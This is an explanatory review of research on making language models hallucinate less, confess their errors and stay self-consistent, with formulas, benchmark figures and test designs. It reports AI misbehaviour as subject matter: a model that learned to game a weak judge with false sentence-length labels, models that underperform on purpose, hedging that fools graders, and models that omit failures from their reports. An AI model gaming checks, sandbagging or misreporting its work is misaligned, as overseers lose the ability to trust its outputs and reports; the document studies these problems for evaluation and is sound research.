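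OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions, which are reports of errors in those answers. The task was to write sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge often accepted these labels. During training, the judge got worse at catching bad answers, while the confessions improved until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

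The argument is weaker for invented facts. If a model makes up a birthday and reports that the date is right, a judge without access to the facts has no reason to object, so h may be close to 1. An honest report would have no trick to describe. It could only express doubt in its section on uncertainties, and the model would have to notice that doubt first. In many hallucinations, the model doesn't realise that it has made a mistake. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, including cases like these.

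OpenAI's headline figure is an average false negative rate of 4.4% across tests of a version of GPT-5 Thinking, including tests for hallucination and cheating. OpenAI defines this rate as the share of all cases in which the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. The share of violations that went unreported must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

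OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". This is nearly inevitable because the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, so nothing in the confession changes the answer's score. Confessions alone leave the first answer as likely to be false as before, but a developer could use them to find faulty training tasks or to decide which answers to show.

### Honesty or thoroughness

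Sam Marks, a co-author of the Anthropic study, doubts that confession training makes models more honest. He argues that self-report training improves honesty only where the model would otherwise have lied, citing the experiment in which GPT-4.1 trained only on truthful replies and gained almost nothing. As far as anyone knows, GPT-5 Thinking wasn't lying in its reports before the training. It already confessed fairly well. The OpenAI team found no deliberate omissions among the missed confessions, and Gabriel Wu confirmed that the same was true before the training. Marks's best guess is therefore that the reports improved because the model became more thorough.

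At first Marks also suspected that the model had learned to write what its judge rewarded. He dropped this explanation after Wu and Boaz Barak pointed out that the tests used a different judge, which checked for one specific kind of misbehaviour. Wu conceded that a weaker version might be true. Longer reports mention more possible faults, which gives any judge more to find, and on some tests the model made slightly more false confessions after training.

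Barak accepts that the tests weren't designed to tempt the model to lie in its report and that blatant lying was rare, but he still sees real improvement. In the comparison that Barak and colleagues published, a model that had misbehaved often said before training that it was unsure whether it had. After training, it was much more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model has a reason to do badly on purpose. Most of the failures on that test were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it wanted to avoid a high score. Such reports are incomplete, and it isn't obvious whether to call them dishonest.

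Wu's best reply is the experiment with sentence lengths. That model learned to cheat during training without being told to, as models do in ordinary development, and its confessions still became more accurate. Wu adds that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is nearly the same as being more honest.

The experiment had no control in which the model learns to cheat without confession training. Wu thinks the accuracy of the model's reports would fall in such a control, Barak thinks it would stay flat, and Marks thinks it would stay flat or rise slightly, because a model that has learned a trick is well placed to recognise it. If Wu is right, confession training prevents a decline in honesty, but if Marks is right, the model would have reported its cheating when asked even without that training.

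Marks has the stronger argument about the published results, because a test that gives a model no incentive to lie can't show that the model has stopped lying. But the distinction matters less for hallucination than for deception. Someone who asks a model to check a biography wants it to check each claim and find the false ones, which mostly requires thoroughness.

Researchers also disagree about the special format. OpenAI hopes that rewarding the report separately will keep it honest even if the model learns to mislead users in its answers. Wang and colleagues similarly trained models to make only honest statements in a marked section of the reply. The models still sometimes lied there about the same things they lied about elsewhere, and the format worked no better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though, so reinforcement learning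 on a larger scale might work better.

### Whether the habit survives more training

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what this does to a model that has already learned to admit failure. The main task was to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the reward depended only on success. When the model failed, it could acknowledge this, end without comment or present the wrong answer as correct.

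Across 20 repeats of the same training with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of problems solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate. The effect on honesty varied by chance from run to run, with no steady decline. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before the training to 63% after, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate.

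Very small differences in training can change the outcome. Splitting each batch of training examples into pieces of a different size, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%. In the most extreme of eight other tests, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway checkpoint, varying only the later random sampling, and admission rates ended between 11% and 88%.

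The variation also occurs in behavior other than admissions. When the training examples included the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reporting an error when asked directly may be more stable than admitting one unprompted, because the question acts as a cue. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the two.

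They reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on answers that failed but had the right format. Admission rates became much more consistent across runs, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved somewhat fewer problems, while a 7-billion-parameter one solved slightly more. A developer who finds this method impractical can put the self-report training last, or keep rewarding reports throughout training, as OpenAI does. Either way, the developer needs to measure the admission rate on the final model, and on more than one training run, because the rate can change with almost no sign of it in the success rate.

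## Training for consistency: when it reduces hallucination and when it preserves errors

Self-report training teaches a model to contradict its earlier answer when that answer was wrong, whereas other researchers want to train models to contradict themselves less. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, and a program can detect the contradiction without knowing which answer is false. Developers can therefore train for consistency without checking facts, but this reduces hallucination only if the model gives up the false answer and keeps the true one.

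### Consistency as a training objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, argue that many failures persist because ordinary training scores each answer separately. In their example, one user suggests that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Another suggests it is harmful, and the model agrees that people should not eat too much of it. Each answer might get a high score, so the problem only appears when someone compares them.

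Their solution is to add a function, φ, that scores groups of answers. For two questions, x₁ and x₂, with answers y₁ and y₂, the basic version is

φ = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) holds and S(y₁, y₂) does not; otherwise φ = 0

R is a relation between the questions, and S is the relation that the answers should then have. Training can maximise

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂)]

where L(θ) is an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, E is the average over answers that the model samples, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

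Different choices of R and S enforce different relations:

- **The same answer:** the model should answer alike when only the wording or the user's opinion changes. This is consistency across samples.
- **Answers that change together:** if the model learns a new fact, its answers to related questions should change to match.
- **Descriptions that match behaviour:** what the model says about its own answers should fit those answers. Generator-evaluator consistency belongs here.

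Factual coherence is an example of answers changing together. R holds when two statements contradict each other, and S holds when the model gives them opposite verdicts. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Training for this consistency would teach the model to apply a new fact wherever it is relevant instead of memorising one sentence.

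But four emperors have followed Meiji, so the "fact" in this example is false. The objective can't detect this, so a model that accepts the false statement and everything that follows from it gets a perfect score.

Taken literally, the rule can penalise a correct model. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1901" contradict each other, and both are false. A model that correctly rejects both loses a point for giving them the same verdict, while a model that wrongly accepts one loses nothing. The rule should penalise a model only for accepting both.

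Calibration is an example of descriptions matching behaviour. The model states the probability q that it will answer a question correctly, then answers it N times:

φ = score(q, share of the N answers that are right)

The score is highest when the stated confidence matches the fraction of answers that are right. For example, if the score is minus the squared difference between them and seven of ten answers are right, a stated confidence of 70% scores 0 and one of 95% scores −0.0625.

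Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't work out this score by itself, because someone has to say which answers are right. Counting how many answers agree with the most common one is no substitute because, like R-Tuning's entropy measure, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. Damani and colleagues' reward for accuracy and confidence, which the position paper cites as an example of this approach, also depends on a grader with the right answers.

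### Which answer the model gives up

Pres and colleagues describe a common method of training for consistency, which samples answers to related questions and fine-tunes the model on the groups of answers that are consistent. This method can make a model less accurate.

Suppose a developer asks a model two questions in separate conversations. The first is whether the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 or 1899, and the model wrongly answers 1899 90% of the time. The second is whether the tower was open to visitors in 1890, and the model rightly says yes 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) There are two consistent pairs of answers:

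- 1889 and yes, both true: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06
- 1899 and no, both false: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

The false pair is six times as common, so it makes up 86% of the training data. If the model learns to give each answer as often as it appears in those data, and the developer then repeats the procedure, the results are as follows:

| | Says 1889 (true) | Says it was open in 1890 (true) | Pairs that contradict |
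|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| After one round | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| After two rounds | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Both the contradictions and the correct answers have nearly disappeared. Changing the correct answers was the easiest way to remove the contradictions because the model was less confident in them than in the false ones.

The same procedure would have helped if the model had been more confident about the second question, because consistency training moves a model's less confident answers toward agreement with its more confident ones. If the model had answered yes 95% of the time, the share of answers giving 1889 would have risen from 10% to 68% after one round and 82% after two.

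More related questions can also help. The odds multiply, so it would take six questions like the second one, at 60% each, to outweigh the false date. This assumes the model answers most of them correctly. If it has confused a person with a namesake, its answers about that person's birthplace, education and career may all be wrong and still support each other.

Training a model to repeat its most common answer reduces errors only when that answer is correct. Suppose the correct year is 1889 and the model gives it 40% of the time. If the other 60% of its answers are spread over a dozen dates, the training would make it always right, but if they are all 1899, it would make it always wrong. When the model doesn't have the information, as with Adam Kalai's birthday, it would learn to give one arbitrary date every time. Its answers would then no longer disagree, and disagreement is a useful warning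 of error. The SimpleQA experiment reduced errors by having models abstain when two answers disagreed.

A model can also avoid contradictions by abstaining on every question. Pres and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest combining consistency with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Neither method identifies the correct date in the Eiffel Tower example, and limiting drift favours the false pair because it is closer to what the model already outputs.

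Some evidence suggests that better models are more consistent. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme, measures how well a separate model can predict a model's answer to one question from its answers to others. This measure correlated strongly with ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but those votes are only a rough guide to truth.

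In the post's experiments, which trained a model on one measure and tested it on others, no setup improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Training forecasts against real outcomes did make the model more consistent. Improving accuracy may therefore improve consistency more readily than the reverse, although the authors describe the study as preliminary.

Consistent answers don't guarantee a stable underlying belief. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had a 14-billion-parameter model secretly pick a number and answer yes/no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had picked. One kind of fine-tuning cut the share of games with a visible contradiction from 100% to 14%, but the secret number still changed in 32% of turns, compared with 37% before. Another kind cut those changes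 to 14% of turns but left visible contradictions in 100% of games. The figures are noisy, but they suggest that a developer can reduce one problem with little or no effect on the other.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models with higher generator-evaluator consistency give safer answers. They found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes.

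The study compared ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produces something that should meet a condition, then judges in a separate prompt whether it does. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then tries to answer its own question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then denied that the line had all of them.

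Twelve tests covered 491 concepts and 3,951 instances. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled the results so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average over all models ranged from −0.08 on the hardest test to 0.91 on the easiest.

The medical part of the study used 215 physician-confirmed mistakes in AI medical advice. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness, and the model discusses anxiety before it gives any urgent safety instructions. The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts and measured how often each model repeated them. They then estimated how this rate varied with consistency, controlling for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the same concept. That accuracy averaged 90%, so exam scores alone wouldn't have revealed these mistakes.

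| Analysis of 440 model–concept pairs | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for links between results on the same concept | 1.12 | 0.22 | below 0.000001 |
| Also allowing for links between results from the same model | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.036 |
| The same, without the "incomplete reason" test | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

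A coefficient of 1.12 means a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. If the less consistent model repeats 50% of the mistakes, the more consistent one would repeat about 56%. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the 56% estimate is just over 50% to about 61%.

The second row is a fairer test than the first because the comparison is mostly between models, and 49 results from one model are not 49 independent pieces of evidence. Even its p-value is probably too low. It uses a formula that works best with many models, and a standard adjustment for having only nine or ten raises it to about 0.07. (One appendix excludes Gemini 3 Pro from this analysis, while another counts ten models.)

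The result also depends heavily on the "incomplete reason" test, in which a model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then labels the reasoning as complete or incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this with medical advice that leaves out a warning. But a model scores as consistent when it detects that something is missing, which ought to make it better at catching such omissions, so it is unclear why a high score should go with more mistakes.

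The last row shows no clear relationship within a model. If models repeated mistakes because they misapplied a concept the same way when writing and when checking, they should tend to make the most mistakes on the concepts where they are most consistent. The data don't show this, but they can't rule it out. Each model's score on a concept seems to come from about a dozen yes/no results, so few that noise could easily hide a real relationship.

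With only ten models, many other differences could explain the correlation. The models come from five companies, and those from the same company probably share training methods and data. A model that tends to answer "yes" will also look consistent whenever "yes" is the consistent answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work, and that their analysis doesn't establish a cause.

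The study gives a developer good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence of safety. It doesn't show that training a model to be more consistent would cause more mistakes. To test that, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without a consistency objective and compare their mistakes.

### Giving up a correct answer when someone objects

Models can also contradict themselves too readily. For example, when a user says "I don't think that's right" about a correct date, the model may apologise and give a false one.

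Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied both tendencies in one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. The models then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers let the models see their first answer half the time and replaced it with "xx" the rest of the time.

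The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the city.

This bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model. The model then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Similarly, Tsui found that models correct a mistake less readily when it appears in their own reply.

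However, in a task so easy that the model could always identify which of two numbers was even, it changed a wrong answer planted as its first answer 74.5% of the time. The bias probably matters most when the model is uncertain.

Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a model is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 63%

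so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. A move of that size here would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

Gemma often changed its answer even when the advice was no better than chance. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

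The experiment used two-way choices with advice from an imaginary model, so the exact rates may not apply when a user objects in ordinary conversation. The rates also combine justified and unjustified changes of mind. Still, the experiment shows why a single instruction to be "more consistent" or "more open to correction" is unlikely to work. The first would strengthen the bias towards visible answers, and the second the overreaction to criticism.

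A developer also can't rely on telling the model to keep its answer when it reports high confidence. Kumaran argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that this confidence may mostly reflect the model's commitment to the answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

The consistency objective could help a model keep its answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Pres and colleagues propose penalising a model when its answer changes with the user's stated opinion. But the penalty must not apply when the user offers evidence, or the model will learn to ignore good corrections. A model that always answers 1899 would also avoid the penalty, whether or not that date is correct, so the developer still needs to know which answers are right.

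### When to hold to earlier text

A model should hold to an earlier claim when the claim had support and nothing new bears on it. Support can come from, for example, a source in the conversation, a calculation the model can repeat, or a correct answer to a separate question, but not from the model having already made the claim.

| Earlier claim | What happens next | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The model continues its answer | Stay consistent with the claim |
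| Supported | The user objects without a reason | Check again, and keep the claim if it holds up |
| Supported | The user gives a source or an argument | Weigh the new evidence, and explain any change |
| Unsupported | The model notices the problem | Retract the claim or express doubt |
| Unsupported | The user proposes another answer without a reason | Admit the lack of support, and don't adopt the user's answer just to agree |

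The second row calls for a check because even a bare objection can carry some information. Its strength depends on how often users object to right and wrong answers:

new odds of being right = old odds × (share of right answers they object to) / (share of wrong answers they object to)

Suppose users object to 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After an objection, a model that was rightly 95% sure should drop to about 76% and keep its answer, while one that was rightly 70% sure should drop to about 28% and stop asserting it. The same objection can therefore justify either keeping or dropping an answer, and a model can only choose correctly if its confidence is calibrated.

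Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is too reluctant to change its first answer when it can see that answer, and too eager to change it when it sees an objection, so the check should probably hide both. A program could ask the model the original question again in a new context, preferably in several wordings, and compare the new answers with the old one. In the learned self-verification method of Altinisik and colleagues, the model already answers the probe question without seeing the draft.

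A fresh check will still miss an error that the model makes every time. To correct those errors, the developer needs evidence from outside the model, either in the training data or from a search when the user objects. The developer can then reward consistency only between claims which that evidence supports, so the model isn't rewarded for making its other answers agree with a false one.

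## How to test a model for both hallucination and self-contradiction

A model may hallucinate less only because it abstains more, or contradict itself less only because it defends its mistakes. To detect either problem, a developer needs several tests, preferably run on the same questions before and after training. The six tests below start with single facts and move on to long answers and conversations.

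### Short questions with the option to abstain

Ask questions that have one short, checkable answer, and tell the model that it may say "I don't know". If it gets R right and W wrong and abstains on A, out of N questions in total, then

accuracy = R / N

hallucination rate over all questions = W / N

hallucination rate over attempted questions = W / (R + W)

Next, repeat the questions on which the model abstained, but require an answer. If it gets M of them right, then

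over-abstention = M / (R + M)

Sampling several answers to each question keeps lucky guesses from inflating M. M can also be used to calculate the share of abstentions that avoided an error, (A − M)/A, which *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) calls abstention precision.

The best-known leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), uses a different denominator. It ​has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which the team wrote for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is W/(N − R), the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Its headline score is 100 × (R − W)/N, so a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds.

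These are some of the models tested at the launch in November 2025, without search or other tools. I calculated the missing figures from the reported ones, ignoring partly correct answers when counting attempts.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
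| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate (last column), yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. People often misread this rate. When Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, Vice explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false. The same model had the highest accuracy of any that Artificial Analysis had tested.

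A model can hallucinate less because it abstains more, and still get as much right as a model that hallucinates more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions of 38.8% of the people and things in the test. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7%.

The test also needs questions that the model can answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a set of 100 questions on which the model should always abstain, so a program that writes only "ABSTAIN" would get full marks. On a separate set of 50 questions, some of them answerable, GPT-4o made no false statements when told to abstain if unsure, but it also declined 10% of the answerable questions.

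Finally, the developer can repeat the test with different penalties stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. If the developer tells the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, at most about a quarter of its attempted answers should be wrong. A model that makes the same errors at every stated threshold is not following the instruction.

### Long answers, checked by claim and by position

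Have the model write biographies or explanations, split each answer into claims and check each claim against a source. Three measures are useful here:

false-claim rate = false claims / all claims

change with position = false-claim rate in the last fifth − false-claim rate in the first fifth

unmarked contradictions per answer = pairs of incompatible claims / answers

The change with position should be measured in percentage points, because relative increases penalise models that make few errors early on. A pair of claims counts as a contradiction only if the model hasn't retracted either one. Luo and colleagues apply a similar rule across conversation turns, where two replies conflict if they can't both be true, whether or not either is true.

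Some developers instead report the share of answers that contain any error, which depends heavily on answer length. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, 18% of answers with 10 claims contain an error, compared with 55% of answers with 40 claims. Comparisons should therefore use answers of similar length or report the number of true and false claims per answer.

The developer should also count false claims that support an earlier false claim. Without this count, a model that makes such claims looks better than one that contradicts itself, because its false claims are consistent with each other.

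### Answers with a true or false beginning

Fill in the start of the model's answer with a statement, then let the model continue. Half of the statements should be true and half false. Sort the continuations into support, unmarked contradiction, retraction and silence, then calculate

justified withdrawal rate = false statements retracted / false statements tested

false withdrawal rate = true statements retracted / true statements tested

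The justified withdrawal rate is the same as retraction recall. Unlike retraction precision, neither rate depends on how many of the test's statements are false.

The false statements should come from the model's own answers. Yang and Jia did this and kept only the errors that each model could recognise when asked separately, so the test differed for each model. A fair comparison between models also needs a shared set of questions, including errors that some of the models can't recognise.

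Planting false statements that the model would never write can give misleading results, because models detect such errors more readily than their own. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can check for this problem by comparing the average log-probability per token of the planted statements with that of the model's own false statements. If the planted ones are much less probable, the test probably overstates how well the model corrects itself.

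### Follow-up questions and objections

In the follow-up test, the model answers a question and the tester then asks whether the answer was right. The tester calculates the same two withdrawal rates, one over the answers the model actually got right and one over those it got wrong. Half of the follow-ups should be "Is your answer correct?" and half "Is there a mistake in your answer?", so that a model that habitually says "yes" or "no" doesn't look honest.

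If the conversation continues afterwards, the follow-up should go in a separate copy of it, so that the reply can't influence later turns. Luo and colleagues did this in their guessing game, in which a model secretly picks a number. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V3.1 visibly contradicted itself in 29% of games, down from 81%, but the number it claimed to have picked changed in 54% of turns, up from 38%. A test of the visible replies alone would have missed that increase. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 games, so they are imprecise.

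The objection test starts with answers that the model got right. The tester writes "I don't think that's right", gives no reason, and measures

caving rate = right answers abandoned / right answers challenged

Models also change their answers when no one objects, so some conversations should only ask the model to answer again. The effect of an objection is the rate of changed answers after an objection minus the rate in these conversations. Other conversations should give the model good evidence against a wrong answer, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

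### The same question in other words

Ask each question in k different wordings, each in a new conversation. If nₐ of the replies give answer a, with "I don't know" counting as one of the possible answers, then

agreement = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Agreement is the chance that two separate replies picked at random give the same answer. If three of five replies date the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and two to 1899, agreement is (6 + 2)/20, or 40%. Since a model can be consistently wrong, the developer should report separately how many questions it gets right in every wording and how many it gets wrong in the same way every time.

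### A scorecard for two models

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each with a short explanation, and then say whether their answers were right. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 600 / 100 / 300 | 700 / 250 / 50 |
| Abstentions it gets right when it must answer | 90 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 10% | 25% |
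| Hallucination rate, attempted questions | 14% | 26% |
| Over-abstention | 13% | 1.4% |
| Unmarked contradictions (per attempted answer) | 84 (0.12) | 19 (0.02) |
| Justified withdrawals | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| False withdrawals | 60 of 600 (10%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |

Model A hallucinates less and Model B contradicts itself less. We can rank them by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. The table shows these scores, the scores with one more point deducted for each contradiction, and the scores after the follow-up, where a withdrawn answer gets 0.

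| Score | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, answers only | 600 | 550 | 500 | 300 |
| Model B, answers only | 700 | 575 | 450 | −50 |
| Model A, with contradictions | 516 | 466 | 416 | 216 |
| Model B, with contradictions | 681 | 556 | 431 | −69 |
| Model A, after the follow-up | 540 | 520 | 500 | 420 |
| Model B, after the follow-up | 686 | 586 | 486 | 86 |

On answers alone, Model A wins if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good (c > 2/3). Deducting a point for each contradiction raises this threshold to 1.1, so Model B wins at c = 1. The follow-up moves the threshold to about 0.9. It doesn't improve Model A's score at c = 1, because Model A withdraws as many right answers as wrong ones.

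The right penalty for a contradiction is debatable, because the score may already include a deduction for the false claim, and the reader can at least tell from a contradiction that something is wrong. A developer should read the explanations that follow Model B's 250 wrong answers before praising it for consistency.

### Errors made by the judge

Most of these tests use another model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes can change the ranking. Suppose Model B learns to add "I think" to its answers, and the judge treats 150 of its wrong answers as abstentions but still gives full credit for the right ones. The judge then counts 700 right answers and 100 wrong ones for Model B, so Model B beats Model A at every penalty, although its answers still contain the same false dates.

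To check whether hedging affects a judge's verdicts, a tester can give the judge the same wrong answers with and without a hedge and count how many verdicts change. The tester should put hedged claims in a separate category and check how often they are true. Simple text matching doesn't solve the problem. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts an output as an abstention if it begins with "ABSTAIN", but a model can open with an apology and then answer anyway.

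Model graders can also reward confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that these graders sometimes accept a wrong answer as correct, and that on WildBench, which grades replies from 1 to 10, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing a hallucination.

Comparing an automated grader with human graders helps, but the sample has to be large enough. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. Yang and Jia's retraction judge agreed with people on 39 of 40 Wikidata examples and 38 of 40 Celebrity examples, but one disagreement in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Even a small error rate matters for rare events. If a model retracts 3% of its right answers, and the judge mistakes 3% of the other replies for retractions, the measured rate is almost 6%.

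### Where current models stand

The most recent broad comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, which uses the same formulas as the original. A different model leads on each measure:

| Measure | Highest-ranked model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score, 100 × (R − W)/N | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 |
| Accuracy, R/N | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% |
| Hallucination rate, W/(N − R) | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 4% |

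Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) came second on the net score with 48, and Fable 5.1 third with 46. Fable's figures imply it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so if r is the percentage it got right, r − 0.11(100 − r) = 54. That gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is therefore a better choice than Gemini only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon isn't among the top three on the net score, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

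Models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, which suggests that memorising the public questions didn't raise their scores much.

Scores on the original version aren't comparable with those on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. On the original, the best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 43 in August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra took first place with 44 after it came out in September. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate in August, 1%, and must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The net score has a related weakness, because a program that always abstains gets 0, which would have put it fourth of 36 models at the launch.

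Developers now have more reason to care about such scores, because AA-Omniscience v1.1 is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues wanted something close to this, although they would also state the penalty in each question.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when it answers short factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the developer's report on a model's safety and abilities) for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives figures for a deliberately hard multilingual test of such questions. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right.

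OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measures how often the new model's answer contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made errors substantially less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the reported error significantly less often, especially with little reasoning. But because OpenAI chose conversations where earlier models had failed, a new model that makes just as many errors on different questions would look better on this test. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

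The same document includes a simple test of whether a model reports its own limits. The task needs a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

These developer results cover short questions well but long answers only partly, because OpenAI's two measures of factual errors don't record where in an answer the errors occur or count contradictions. For follow-up questions, OpenAI has published its research on confessions. Anthropic reports two tests that resemble the objection test. One asks questions with a false premise, and Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time. The other uses system prompts that tell the model to assert something it knows is false, and Mythos 5.1 followed these prompts more often than other recent Claude models. Neither test measures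 how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects.

None of these release figures covers prefilled answers or reworded questions, so the evidence on those comes from research papers, mostly on older or smaller models. Anyone with access to a model can test rewording, follow-ups and objections through ordinary conversation. Prefilling requires control over how the model's reply begins, which outside testers may not have. Developers can therefore best measure how often a model retracts a false statement partway through an answer.
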